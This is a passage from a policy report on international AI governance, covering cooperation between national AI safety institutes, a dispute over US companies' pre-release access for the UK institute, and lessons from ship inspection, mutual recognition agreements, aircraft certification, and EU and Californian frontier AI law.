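| UK–Canada | Lessons on resilience; sensitive reports through the Five Eyes intelligence alliance | Work on compatible security standards; the two will "explore" coordinated evaluations | Regular exchanges on frontier capabilities; the two will "explore" staff exchanges |
| UK–Australia | Insights into AI capabilities, risks and harms | Joint research and shared best practice for testing | Staff exchanges |
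| Canada–Korea | Risks, methods, tools and evaluations | Support for compatible guidelines on evaluating frontier AI; the two will "explore" new testing tools | Regular consultations |

The agreement between Britain and Canada probably has the most substance, because the Five Eyes countries (Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States) already have secure channels for secret material. An institute that finds a serious weakness in a model will hesitate to describe it in an email. None of the three agreements, as the governments and IT Pro describe them, sets a deadline for warning a partner about a dangerous model, gives either side access to a developer's systems or obliges anyone to act on a finding. Myuhng-Joo Kim, who heads the Korean institute, said it sees itself "not as a regulator but as a sherpa".

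Vague agreements can still be useful, because officials who already know one another and have agreed how to describe a risk will lose less time in an emergency. But most of the gain comes when one side has something the other lacks. In AI, the most valuable thing to share is early access to new frontier models, and American companies control most of that access.

### When Washington asked for first look

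Bloomberg reports that AISI is the best-funded government AI institute in the world, and leading companies have voluntarily let it test their models before release. On 24 September 2026 Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report the next day. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, and a senior American official gave the reason as "because they're American companies", according to Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*. The aim was to make sure that American systems were secure before partners received them.

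Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from AISI. Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that this was the second time in a month the company had not submitted a model. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, said that no organisation outside the United States had Mythos 5.1, and that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

The timing embarrassed the British government. Andy Burnham, the prime minister, had been in New York that week arguing for AISI to play a leading role in AI safety, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. British officials played down the request and said the two governments were working closely together.

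The American position has some logic. A model that finds software flaws quickly is dangerous to anyone who has not yet fixed theirs, and the White House asked to go first without ruling out sharing later. But two governments cannot both go first, which makes this a distributive problem in Verdier's sense. The British had no way to press their side, because no treaty barred the American request and the companies were free to agree to it. In July, researchers had warned members of Parliament that the country could not rely on continued access to the most advanced systems (Oxford Martin School, *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access*, 2026).

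The interruption seems to have been short. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its request and that American developers could again give AISI early access. The White House did not immediately comment. On 1 December AISI published *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), and OpenAI said that AISI had tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. So access resumed for at least one company. It is less clear whether the American government now routinely tests first, or whether the reversal will survive the next disagreement.

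AISI had built a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in, and expected the test to remain difficult for months. In the December results, GPT-6.2 Astra, with its safeguards against cyberattacks switched off, broke through in 5 hours and 18 minutes at a cost of about $50. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre then urged organisations to reassess their defences at once and said that risk assessments from 2025 or earlier were probably out of date. OpenAI had put the model on sale about two weeks earlier. If the request had stood, AISI would probably have started its tests later, and the warning might have been delayed even more.

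Smaller countries should probably draw a more pessimistic lesson than Britain has. Britain has a well-staffed institute, a close alliance with the United States and agreements with the companies, yet a single request put its early access in doubt, and a country like Kenya has far less to bargain with.

### Ships that cannot avoid the inspector

An older network has avoided this weakness. In 1978 the tanker *Amoco Cadiz* ran aground off Brittany and spilled more than 200,000 tonnes of crude oil. The country where a ship is registered, known as its flag state, has the main duty to check that it is safe, but some flag states check very little. In 1982, partly in response to the spill, fourteen European maritime authorities signed the Paris Memorandum of Understanding on Port State Control. Each agreed to inspect foreign ships in its own ports with its own inspectors and to share the records.

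Each authority originally agreed to inspect a quarter of the foreign ships that called at its ports. If 100 ships each visit the same four countries, and each country inspects 25 of them at random without shared records, the inspectors will miss about 32 ships entirely and board many others two or three times. If each country can see which ships the others have checked, the same 100 inspections can cover all 100 ships.

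The authorities later began to use the records to choose which ships to inspect. Since 2011 their database has given every ship a risk profile based on its type, age, flag, operator and past defects. Ships with the worst profiles are due for inspection about every six months, and those with the best only every two to three years. The authorities also publish white, grey and black lists of flags, based on how often inspectors detained each flag's ships over three years. A grey- or black-listed ship that inspectors detain repeatedly can lose access to every port in the region for months. This gives owners a reason to leave badly run registers and the registers a reason to improve.

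In the mid-1990s roughly 10% of inspections ended in a detention, compared with about 3% or 4% in recent years. Inspectors now make about 17,000 inspections a year. Sharing records is unlikely to explain the whole fall, because the EU also made the main commitments legally binding on its members in 1995 and the safety rules became stricter. The inspectors also enforce international conventions on safety and pollution that most countries have ratified, so they had common rules before they began to coordinate. AI inspectors have no such conventions to apply. Other regions copied the ship inspection arrangement, beginning with Latin America in 1992 and the Asia-Pacific region in 1993.

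A ship has to enter port to unload, which puts it under the port's law. Panama cannot require Rotterdam to wait for a Panamanian inspection before inspecting Panamanian ships. No single member can shut the system down. When the others suspended Russia in 2022, they lost its inspections and carried on with their own. The interests also align as Verdier's argument requires, because a rusting tanker threatens the coast of the country that inspects it, while a foreign owner bears most of the cost of a detention.

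Most AI institutes can test a model before release only if the developer hands it over. A government could change this by making pre-release testing a condition of selling in its market. That is easier for the EU than for Kenya, because a developer could skip a small market, and people there might still reach the model online by disguising their location. But if several countries had this power, each would have its own findings to share, and the US government could not stop the exchange by asking two companies to wait.

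## Accepting another country's rules or tests

Countries that coordinate can share test results and still make a developer pass a separate test in each country. Mutual recognition reduces this repetition. Nicolaidis and Shaffer (2005), in *Transnational Mutual Recognition Regimes*, define it as a commitment that a firm may sell in every participating country whatever it can lawfully sell in one. Governments do this by transferring authority from the host country, where the customer is, to the home country, where the product comes from. If Canada and Japan made such a commitment, consumers in each country would rely on the other country's officials to check products from there.

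If Canada accepted Japan's AI rules or tests, the two governments would not need an international body or a common law. But Canadian ministers would have to answer to voters for decisions that Japanese officials made, which causes many of the difficulties with recognition.

### Recognising rules and recognising tests

A country can accept another's rule, its conformity assessment, or both. Suppose a Japanese company makes software that looks for tumours in chest X-rays and wants to supply Canadian hospitals. Canada requires such software to find at least 90% of tumours, and Japan requires 85%.

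| Rule that applies in Canada | A Canadian laboratory tests | A Japanese laboratory tests |
|---|---|---|
| Canada's (90%) | No recognition: the company meets Canada's rule and takes Canada's test | Canada accepts the test only: the company takes it at home but must still reach 90% |
| Japan's (85%) | Canada accepts the rule only: 85% is enough, but Canada checks the figure itself | Canada accepts both: Japanese approval is enough |
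| A common rule (say 88%) | The two countries share a target, and the company takes the test twice | The two countries share a target, and one test serves both |

Software that finds 87% of tumours would pass only under Japan's rule, whichever laboratory tested it. A government that accepts foreign tests but keeps its own rule therefore keeps its own level of safety, as long as the foreign laboratory is competent and honest. If it accepts foreign rules as well, it may have to admit products that it forbids its own firms to sell.

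Governments have mostly been cautious and accepted only other countries' tests, not their rules. The *Agreement on mutual recognition between the European Community and Canada*, for example, does not oblige either side to accept the other's standards.

Accepting another country's tests but not its rules limits the savings. Suppose five countries have five different rules. Without recognition, a Japanese company needs five tests in five countries. If the other four accept tests done in Japan, the company still needs five tests, and the Japanese laboratory has to learn five sets of rules. If they also accept Japan's rule, one test is enough. Nicolaidis and Shaffer warn that when rules stay different, the hoped-for division of labour between regulators may be "only a mirage".

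Exporters seem to find certification procedures harder than the technical requirements themselves. Cernat's *How Important are Mutual Recognition Agreements for Trade Facilitation?* cites a survey of more than 8,000 EU exporters, who reported over 2,300 problems with certification. More than 90% of these problems came at least partly from the procedure rather than from meeting the technical requirement. One Greek frozen yoghurt exporter paid a foreign certifier €60,000 a year because Greece had no accredited body that could certify the product as halal.

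If countries accepted each other's tests, an AI developer would need fewer staff to deal with testers and could show its confidential methods to one laboratory instead of five. Unlike a maker of physical goods, it would save little on shipping samples, because laboratories can test many models over the internet.

### Conditions, monitoring and a way out

Nicolaidis and Shaffer call recognition "managed" because governments attach conditions to it. Before an agreement starts, each side can demand evidence that the other's rules, laboratories and inspectors are good enough. Canada might send staff to watch Japanese laboratories test X-ray software for a year. The importing country can also keep some checks. A Japanese certificate might replace most of Canada's testing but not a trial on scans from Canadian hospitals, whose patients and machines may differ from Japan's. The agreement might cover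 only some products, such as software whose findings a radiologist always reviews. Once sales begin, the two regulators can monitor each other's work, notify each other of rule changes and withdraw if they lose confidence.

Negotiators can loosen one of these safeguards if they tighten another. Regulators that barely know each other might start with a few products and many extra checks, then add products and drop checks as they gain experience.

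Accepting another country's tests takes staff and money, though it can also save some. An official at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines and medical devices, told Nicolaidis and Shaffer that relying on European tests would free resources for checking products from elsewhere, such as surgical gloves made in Malaysia. Poorer countries may need help before others will accept their checks. In 2002 the EU began a five-year, €45 million project to help 17 African countries improve how they handled and tested fish for export. Kenya's AI institute, which has no recorded role in running models, would probably need similar support before other regulators accepted its certificates.

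Agreements usually let either side leave. Under the *Agreement on Mutual Recognition* between the EU and the United States, a party that believes the other has denied it market access must consult the other before terminating. Nicolaidis and Shaffer point out that leaving an agreement may not restore control over the market, and ask how Britain could stop its citizens watching foreign satellite television. Similarly, Canada could order its hospitals to stop using the X-ray software, but it could not retrieve a model whose weights people had already downloaded.

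### Rules without an agreement

Where countries have no recognition agreement, the host country usually applies its own rules to foreign and domestic products alike, a principle called national treatment. Under the EU's AI Act, for example, an American developer that sells in Europe has the same duties as a European one.

Nicolaidis and Shaffer add that countries recognise many foreign rules without deciding to. When the United States imports Korean computer chips, it usually accepts that Korean environmental law governed the factory. Similarly, a country with no AI law that lets its residents subscribe to an American chatbot has in effect accepted whatever testing the United States requires, without setting conditions or asking for anything in return.

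A government can also decide on its own that another country's system is good enough, which regulators call an equivalence decision. TACD's *Briefing Paper on Mutual Recognition Agreements* (2001), from a coalition of American and European consumer groups, explains that equivalence leaves two different standards in place but treats them as the same because in theory they produce similar results. Two countries can build a mutual agreement on such a decision. When only one country makes the decision, the other gets no commitment it can enforce, and the first can withdraw the decision without the other's consent.

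The EU's decisions on personal data show how fragile the acceptance of another country's rules is. EU law restricts companies from sending Europeans' data abroad unless the data stay protected, and the European Commission can declare that a foreign system protects data adequately. In 2000 it did so for American companies that promised to follow privacy principles called Safe Harbour. According to Nicolaidis and Shaffer, European privacy officials had examined a private American certifier and were reassured by the enforcement powers of the US Federal Trade Commission, though one legal scholar doubted that the agency had those powers.

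The EU's Court of Justice struck the decision down in 2015, in a case that the Austrian campaigner Max Schrems brought after Edward Snowden's disclosures about American surveillance. The principles restrained companies but not American intelligence agencies, and Europeans had no effective way to challenge those agencies in court. The Commission approved a replacement, Privacy Shield, in 2016, and more than 5,000 companies had relied on it by the time the court struck it down in 2020 for similar reasons. A third arrangement, from 2023, survived a challenge in the EU's General Court in September 2025, and the challenger appealed.

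European officials had concentrated on the companies, but both arrangements failed because of the US government's powers. An AI certificate could have the same gap, because a laboratory might examine a developer thoroughly and still miss what a government can secretly order that developer to do.

One-sided decisions are also useful for applying pressure. In 2019 the European Commission let its recognition of Switzerland's stock exchanges lapse during a dispute over a wider treaty, although Swiss supervision had not worsened.

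### Blackcurrant liqueur and the European market

The best-known case of recognising foreign rules concerned Cassis de Dijon, a French blackcurrant liqueur with between 15% and 20% alcohol. German law required fruit liqueurs to contain at least 25%. In 1979 the European Court of Justice ruled that Germany could not keep the drink out on consumer protection grounds, because a label showing the alcohol content would protect buyers well enough. Under the same principle, member states had to accept products lawfully sold in other member states, though they could still refuse a product for good reasons, such as protecting public health.

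In practice, firms and officials often ignored mutual recognition. The European Commission's *Facilitating the access of products to the markets of other Member States* (2003) acknowledged that many of them were unfamiliar with the principle. Companies that wanted to start selling quickly often changed the product to suit local rules, even when this cost more. More than a decade later, a Commission impact assessment still concluded that where the EU had no common rules, mutual recognition "is not being applied". The principle was even harder to extend to services. In 2004 the Commission proposed letting firms provide many services across the EU under their home country's law, but legislators dropped that principle from the final directive after strong opposition.

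Recognition has worked better for goods such as toys, for which the EU has common safety requirements. A laboratory that one member state has approved can certify a product for all of them. National officials meet to compare their experience, and the Commission can take a government to court if it refuses to accept the certification. Even with these institutions, which few other groups of countries have, the EU has had difficulties with different national rules. This suggests that recognition may not be able to replace agreement on the rules.

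### Six industries across the Atlantic

On 20 June 1997 the United States and the EU concluded an agreement covering six industries, according to a notice in the Federal Register (1998), the US government's official journal. It took effect in December 1998. Large companies on both sides had lobbied for it through a joint business forum. Each side kept its own rules but agreed to accept the other's tests or inspections, and the results varied widely.

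| Industry | American agency | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Telecommunications equipment | Federal Communications Commission (FCC) | Still in use |
| Electromagnetic compatibility (whether devices interfere with one another) | FCC | Still in use |
| Electrical safety | Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) | Failed; by 2002 the EU was preparing to withdraw from this part |
| Recreational craft | Coast Guard | The United States repeated this part in a 2005 agreement with Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein |
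| Medical devices | FDA | Never came into full operation |
| Medicine factories | FDA | Unused for almost two decades, then successful |

In telecommunications, both the industry and the regulator were willing to adopt mutual recognition. In 1998 the FCC began to let private laboratories certify new equipment, which it had previously done itself, so it could accept European laboratories on similar terms. *U.S.-EU MRA and the U.S.–EEA EFTA States Mutual Recognition Agreements*, from the US standards agency NIST, describes how an American laboratory qualifies to test for the European market. First, an accreditation body checks the laboratory's competence and approves it. The laboratory then applies to NIST, which nominates it to the European Commission. NIST continues to monitor the laboratory after the Commission accepts it. The scheme has also kept up with new rules. In September 2025 NIST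 updated its checklist for laboratories that assess the cybersecurity of radio equipment under EU law.

Recognition of electrical safety certificates had few American supporters. US manufacturers could sell in Europe without a certificate from an outside laboratory, while European manufacturers needed one to sell in the United States, so recognition would mainly have helped the US manufacturers' competitors. Laboratories that OSHA had approved also stood to lose business. OSHA and the FDA were reluctant to rely on foreign certificates for safety, and Nicolaidis and Shaffer report that the agencies obstructed the agreement where they thought it compromised their missions.

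In August 2004, Commission staff reviewed this experience and distinguished "traditional" agreements, under which the two sides accept each other's tests but keep different rules, from "enhanced" ones, which are based on common or equivalent rules. According to Nicolaidis and Shaffer, the staff concluded that the traditional approach had "proven unattainable".

The European Commission's companion paper, *Agreements on Conformity Assessment and Acceptance of Industrial Products (ACAAs)* (2004), set out what the EU wanted from neighbouring countries instead. A partner would adopt the relevant EU law, take over every European harmonised standard for the industries concerned and withdraw any conflicting national standard. Its standards body could join some European drafting work, but without a vote. This makes recognition easier because one side copies the other's rules. It may suit a country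 that hopes to join the EU, but the United States and China seem very unlikely to accept it for AI.

### Why medicine inspections eventually worked

The Commission's verdict now looks too pessimistic, because the part of the agreement covering medicine factories later succeeded without either side adopting the other's law. The FDA originally had three years to judge whether each European inspectorate was as good as its own, but the deadline passed without agreement. In 2012 Congress gave the FDA clearer authority to rely on foreign inspections. From 2014 FDA staff observed European inspectorates' audits of one another, and in 2017 the two sides agreed on a new version.

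The FDA recognised the drug inspectorates of eight EU countries on 1 November 2017 and of all 28 by 11 July 2019, more than 21 years after the US and the EU signed the original agreement. The FDA can now rely on a Spanish report about a factory in Spain, and EU regulators can rely on an FDA report about one in Ohio. Each side can still do its own inspections. Since July 2019, companies importing American medicines into the EU have also generally not had to retest each batch in a laboratory.

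The two sides accepted each other's reports on how factories operate but still decided separately whether to approve a medicine, where they often differ. They also assessed inspectorates one at a time, so a weak one could delay only its own recognition. Both had good reason to send fewer inspectors to well-run factories across the Atlantic, because so many ingredients came from India and China and inspectors were needed there.

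Recognition also seems to increase trade. Studies that Cernat reviews found that agreements raised the value of exports by 15% to 40% and the probability of firms exporting new products or entering new markets by up to 50%. Small exporters gain most because a certificate costs about the same whether a company sells ten machines or ten thousand. The studies do not measure whether the products were as safe as before.

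### When the home regulator gets it wrong

Civil aviation should be a good field for accepting another country's rules or tests. Countries share minimum international standards, regulators have worked together for decades, and the UN's aviation agency audits national oversight. Under an agreement that took effect in 2011, Europe's aviation regulator, EASA, can rely on much of the work that America's Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) does on American aircraft, and the FAA can rely on much of EASA's work on European aircraft.

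Boeing added software to the 737 MAX that could push the aircraft's nose down without any command from the pilots. The software relied on one sensor at a time, so a single faulty reading could trigger it. During development, Boeing increased how far the software could move part of the tail from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees, and some of the FAA officials who needed to know did not learn of the change. The FAA, which had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing employees, approved the aircraft in March 2017. EASA accepted it later that month after reviewing selected areas instead of repeating the whole examination.

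A new Lion Air 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, killing 189 people. The FAA let the model keep flying and reminded pilots how to respond if the nose pitched down. In December, an internal FAA analysis estimated that the fleet could have as many as 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nothing changed. In March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed, killing 157 people. The public learned of the FAA's analysis in December 2019.

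China grounded the aircraft the next day and the EU the day after that, both before the United States did. The right to withdraw worked, but only after two crashes. EASA then refused to rely on the FAA's judgement and carried out its own review. The FAA cleared the aircraft to fly again in November 2020, and EASA followed in January 2021 with additional conditions.

A full European examination in 2017 might not have found the flaw. A panel that included nine foreign aviation authorities found in 2019 that Boeing had given the FAA information about the software in fragments, and EASA might have received the same fragments. Suppose each regulator would miss a given flaw one time in ten. Both will miss it only one time in a hundred if they work independently, but one time in ten if the second simply reads the first one's file.

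A recognition agreement for AI might lead a country to accept a check that depended heavily on the developer. If Canada accepted an assessment made under the White House accord, a company's mistake could get past both governments without either having tested the model.

### What AI regulators could build on

Article 39 of the EU's AI Act already allows a laboratory outside the EU to do the work of a "notified body", an organisation that a member state has authorised to assess products. The laboratory's country must have an agreement with the EU, and the laboratory must meet the Act's requirements or an equivalent level of compliance. The Act's preamble encourages the Commission to pursue such agreements.

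Article 39 of the EU AI Act has limited reach because the Act requires a notified body, an approved outside assessor, mainly for AI in products that already need outside assessment, such as many medical devices, and for some biometric systems. Makers of most high-risk systems, including software that screens job applicants, can assess the systems themselves. General-purpose models do not need a notified body's certificate. A Canadian laboratory might therefore be able to certify X-ray software for Europe, but Article 39 would not help with a frontier model.

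The laboratory would also need to know what to test. Bisconti and Galisai (2026), in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*, explain how the EU turns a broad legal duty into something a laboratory can check. The Commission asks the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC for a standard, national delegations draft it, and independent consultants check that its clauses match the law. After the national standards bodies vote, the Commission can cite the standard in the EU's Official Journal. Regulators then presume that a company that follows the standard has met the corresponding legal requirements, so the company does not have to defend its own method in detail.

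*Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald, 2026) reported in January 2026 that the EU's AI standards were still incomplete, although the Commission had already revised its original deadline. A foreign laboratory that sought recognition before the standards were ready would have to guess which methods European authorities would accept.

Certifiers in many countries already audit companies against ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023. The standard covers how an organisation manages AI, including how it assigns responsibility and assesses risks. But Autischer and colleagues point out that it does not set technical requirements for individual AI systems, and that a certificate does not show that a company complies with the AI Act. In principle, a developer could follow proper procedures, hold the certificate and still release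 an unsafe model.

Autischer and colleagues also showed how technical tests can find problems that paperwork may miss. They rebuilt software that recognised emotions in the faces of people watching an interactive film, then assessed it using a detailed catalogue from Fraunhofer, a German research organisation. The data contained too little information about race and age to show whether the software treated different groups fairly. After the researchers used better data and revised the model, the software met the catalogue's criteria on reliability and fairness. This is weak evidence that the software was trustworthy, because they assessed their own work and covered only two of the catalogue's six subjects. But it illustrates that a laboratory has to examine much more than a management certificate covers.

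Accreditation bodies could help connect national systems. They already have international arrangements, ILAC for laboratories and IAF for certifiers, under which they examine one another and treat one another's accreditations as reliable. A certificate from a laboratory approved by Japan's accreditation body can therefore be trusted in Canada. These arrangements do not by themselves oblige a government to accept the certificate for legal purposes. They cover a laboratory's competence at a specified test, so they will be of limited use in AI until people agree on the tests.

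No government appears to have an agreement in force to accept another's test or approval of an AI model in place of its own. The memoranda that AI institutes signed this year cover sharing information and joint work. The EU's recognition agreements with countries such as Canada and Japan predate the AI Act, and the parties would have to extend them to cover it.

Switzerland's experience suggests that updating an agreement can be difficult. In 2021 the EU brought in stricter rules for medical devices and declined to update its recognition agreement with Switzerland while the two sides disagreed over their wider relationship. Swiss manufacturers lost recognition for new devices, even though exporters in Cernat's survey used the Swiss agreement more than any other. AI rules will probably change faster than medical device rules, and each change would give a partner another chance to bargain.

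Few of the proposals so far go into this kind of detail. Marwala calls for mutual recognition of core safety standards. Faveri, Shank and colleagues (2025), in *Aiming for AI Interoperability*, recommend building the same standards into different countries' rules and using certification to connect them. Google's charitable arm funded the work, and simpler rules would benefit large developers, though they would also benefit small ones. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), written by an expert group with Chinese and British leaders, recommends coordinating safety evaluations so that their results are comparable and open to review. The group reviewed public information on 24 countries and found most of them weaker at technical evaluation and checking compliance than at setting up institutions. Other countries could safely accept few results from a country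 whose checks are weak.

### Why AI certificates are hard to accept

Two competent laboratories using the same test may disagree about whether a model passes, because its answers vary from one run to the next. Suppose a rule requires a model to handle 90% of tasks safely, and the model's true rate is 92%. Each laboratory draws 156 tasks, as many as the AI institutes used for their fraud and data-leak tests, from a large common pool. Each laboratory will fail the model by chance nearly one time in five, and the two will reach opposite verdicts about three times in ten. With 2,000 tasks, they would almost always agree.

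Larger tests cannot solve the problem if laboratories use different tasks, graders or software tools, because these differences can change the true rate. Bisconti and Galisai suggest defining reproducibility as the stability of a measured property rather than identical answers. Laboratories would report the range of results across runs, and developers would supply a testing environment that others could rerun. This seems workable for X-ray software, where doctors can establish which scans contain tumours. It would be much harder for an agent with internet access, because testers cannot foresee every situation in which it might cause harm.

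Countries also have to agree on what counts as safe. Bisconti and Galisai argue that general AI standards can define methods but cannot set one acceptable error rate, because a rate that is tolerable in content moderation would be unacceptable in medical diagnosis. Governments disagree even about the same use. Chatbot answers about a banned political movement might be illegal in one country and ordinary speech in another. Two regulators could still recognise each other's tests for a narrow danger, such as help with biological weapons, while keeping their own rules on speech.

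A certificate can also go out of date. The maker of the X-ray software might retrain it on new scans a month after Japan approved it, and the new version might find more tumours in adults and fewer in children. Testing every version in full could be too expensive. Bisconti and Galisai recommend that developers define in advance which changes will require a new assessment, and monitor the system between assessments. Canada and Japan would have to agree on which changes those are, or a product could remain approved in one country after losing its approval in the other. With agents, a customer can also connect an unchanged model to new tools and give it abilities that the laboratory never tested.

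Secrecy may be the hardest problem in relying on foreign tests of frontier models. Before accepting a foreign certificate, a regulator would want to see how the testing laboratory reached its conclusion. But questions that test whether a model can help make a biological weapon may be dangerous to share, and a developer that obtained them could train its model to pass. Developers also want to protect their weights and methods. Britain and Canada can exchange sensitive reports through their intelligence alliance. Canada and Brazil have no equivalent channel, so a Brazilian regulator would have to trust a Canadian laboratory's conclusion without seeing how it was reached.

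Recognition would also be one-sided, because American companies develop many of the leading frontier models. Other countries would mostly be accepting American checks, and the United States would have few foreign checks to accept in return. An American regulator would have less reason to look for harms that fall mainly on people abroad, such as unsafe answers in Kiswahili. There is not yet any official American approval of frontier models for other governments to recognise.

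## Making some rules common and leaving the rest

Mutual recognition tends to break down when partners' rules are too different. Governments can reduce that difference through partial harmonisation, sharing some rules but not others. If Canada and Japan agreed that every developer must report serious AI incidents, each would write the duty into its own law and enforce it with its own officials. Neither would need an international inspectorate, but both would lose the freedom to drop the rule when it became inconvenient.

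### Minimums, ceilings, definitions and forms

Countries can agree on a minimum that each may exceed. If the minimum requires developers to report an incident within 72 hours, Japan may demand a report within 24 hours but may not allow a week. Countries can also set a ceiling on how strict national rules may be. If no country may demand a report in under 72 hours, Canada may allow a week, but Japan may not demand a report within 24 hours.

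Common minimum rules help with cross-border harm. In the earlier example, a government acting alone would not adopt a testing rule that cost its firms $10 million a year and prevented $4 million of damage at home and $20 million abroad. But if two such countries harm only each other and both adopt the rule, each pays $10 million and avoids $24 million of damage, a net gain of $14 million. Each would do even better if only the other country kept the rule, because it would then gain $20 million and pay nothing. So countries that agree on a minimum need a way to detect when one of them stops enforcing it.

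Companies that face conflicting rules often prefer a ceiling, but it does nothing for a country that suffers from a neighbour's laxity.

Two other forms don't set a level of strictness. One is a common definition, which lets different laws refer to the same thing. The most successful example is the OECD's definition of an AI system. The EU's AI Act and California's law on frontier models both use close variants of it. The OECD's wider AI principles have also influenced regulation in Japan, Canada and Latin America, according to Faveri and colleagues.

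With a common reporting format, companies give different regulators the same facts in the same layout. *AI Governance Needs ISO-like Interoperability Protocols, Not Just Laws* (2026) proposes a shared, machine-readable description of an AI system's risks, which would sit alongside existing laws. The same system can be low risk in one jurisdiction and high risk in another, and each regulator could apply its own categories to the shared description without asking the developer for a new one. According to the paper, standards can entrench large companies unless they are open and cheap to follow.

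One law can use several of these forms. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a frontier AI law, lets state officials accept compliance with a federal incident-reporting rule in place of the state's own if the federal rule is at least about as strict, which makes the state rule a minimum. The law also sets a ceiling by stopping cities and counties from adding their own rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. When officials recommend updates to the definition of a frontier model, they must follow any federal definition as far as it suits the law's purposes.

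### Limits on the common part

Governments that adopt common rules usually want protection in case one turns out badly. The simplest protection is to keep each rule's scope narrow. They can also set dates for reviewing the rules, which matters in AI because a threshold that covers only the most powerful models one year may cover ordinary ones three years later.

A safeguard clause lets a country depart from the common rule under stated conditions. Under the EU's treaties, a member state that wants to keep a stricter national rule for reasons such as health or the environment must notify the Commission, which normally has six months to approve or reject it. The AI Act also lets national authorities act against a high-risk system that complies with the law but still endangers people. These clauses are hard to design because the common rule has little effect if countries can depart from it too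 easily, but cautious governments will refuse to sign if departure is too hard.

Peer review puts pressure on governments that sign an agreement but do little to carry it out. The OECD's convention against bribing foreign officials has relied on peer review since the late 1990s, because the OECD cannot enforce the convention. Experts from other member countries first examine whether a country's laws meet the standard, then whether the authorities investigate cases and punish companies. The reports are public, and the country under review cannot block them, according to Infokava's *Ukraine joins the OECD Anti-Bribery Convention* (2026). Ukraine, which completed its accession on 5 December 2026, will go through both phases. For AI, *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) names the UN's periodic review of each country's human rights record and the World Trade Organization's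 review of trade policies as possible models.

Even with these protections, common rules have drawbacks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists lost sovereignty, less room to experiment, long negotiations and less freedom to fit rules to local conditions. Each drawback grows as countries try to make more rules common.

### Choosing what to make common

Dennis, Clare and colleagues (2024) made the most systematic attempt to decide which areas of AI policy should be governed internationally, in *What Should Be Internationalised in AI Governance?*. They judged nine areas by four factors that give states a reason to cooperate: cross-border externalities, regulatory arbitrage, uneven governance capacity (some countries lack the staff or expertise to regulate alone), and interoperability (different countries' systems and rules need to work together). They found strong benefits from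 international governance in five areas and lower or mixed benefits in four. The table gives their results, with an example of what is at stake in each area.

| Policy area | Benefit of international governance | What happens if countries differ |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight of compute providers | Strong | A customer whom one country's cloud company turns away can rent chips in another |
| Content provenance (marks showing where a picture or text came from) | Strong | Software in one country may be unable to read marks added in another |
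| Model evaluations | Strong | Developers repeat tests, and countries without testers have no results of their own |
| Incident monitoring | Strong | Regulators may not hear of a failure that has already happened abroad |
| Risk management protocols | Strong | Developers write several safety plans for one model |
| Data privacy | Lower or mixed | Firms face several laws, but each country keeps the protection its voters chose |
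| Data provenance (records of where training data came from) | Lower or mixed | Disputes, for example over copyright, mostly depend on national law anyway |
| Chip distribution | Lower or mixed | Countries that export chips and countries that want them keep competing |
| Bias mitigation | Lower or mixed | Each country protects the groups that face discrimination there |

Common rules suit the oversight of compute providers better than the distribution of chips. Overseeing compute providers means getting cloud companies to check who is renting their chips and for what. A common rule is valuable here because one lax country can undo everyone else's checks. Chip distribution is about who gets the chips at all, and governments disagree about it because they are competing for them. The American chip rule of November 2026 covers both issues, but a single government imposed it.

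Content provenance is one field where national law soon reaches its limits. California requires AI providers to add markers to generated content, according to I·CONnect's *Governing A.I. Across Borders*, which argues for common verification rules. A marked image can reach a foreign website within seconds, and the marker helps only if that website's software checks for it.

The Centre for Future Generations' *What should be internationalised in AI Governance?*, a summary from one of the partner institutes, recommends handling the four weaker areas nationally or with less international involvement. This seems a sensible starting point, but the four factors show where states would gain from a common rule, not where they could agree on one. The ranking also dates from November 2024, and this summer's break-ins by AI agents have probably strengthened the case for sharing incident reports.

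### One model under two laws

Suppose a company with $20 billion in yearly revenue trains a model using 2 × 10^26 operations (such as additions and multiplications). On 100,000 chips that each perform 10^15 operations a second, this would take about 23 days. The company releases the model in Europe and California.

Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, part of the AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training used more than 10^25 operations. Such models count as posing systemic risk, although a developer can argue that its model is an exception. California's law covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and its heaviest duties apply only to developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue. The example model's training used 20 times the European threshold and twice the Californian one, so both laws apply in full.

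| | EU | California |
|---|---|---|
| Safety planning | Evaluate the model, then assess and reduce systemic risks | Write, publish and follow a safety framework, and review it every year |
| Release | Keep technical documentation and publish a summary of the training data | Publish a report on the model, including summaries of risk assessments and the part outside evaluators played |
| Security | Adequate protection for the model and its physical infrastructure | Set out in the framework how the company protects unreleased weights |
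| Incidents | Report serious incidents "without undue delay" | Report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
| Largest fine | 3% of yearly worldwide sales, or $600 million here | $1 million per violation |

Article 55 of the Act, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, sets the EU's duties on risk, incidents and security. Developers can rely on a code of practice to show that they comply until a harmonised standard is ready. The first standard cited under the Act, in October 2026, covers quality management for high-risk systems, not these duties. California also requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries, normally every three months, of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. Several of this summer's incidents involved a developer's internal research or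 testing, so this requirement may prove one of the law's more useful parts.

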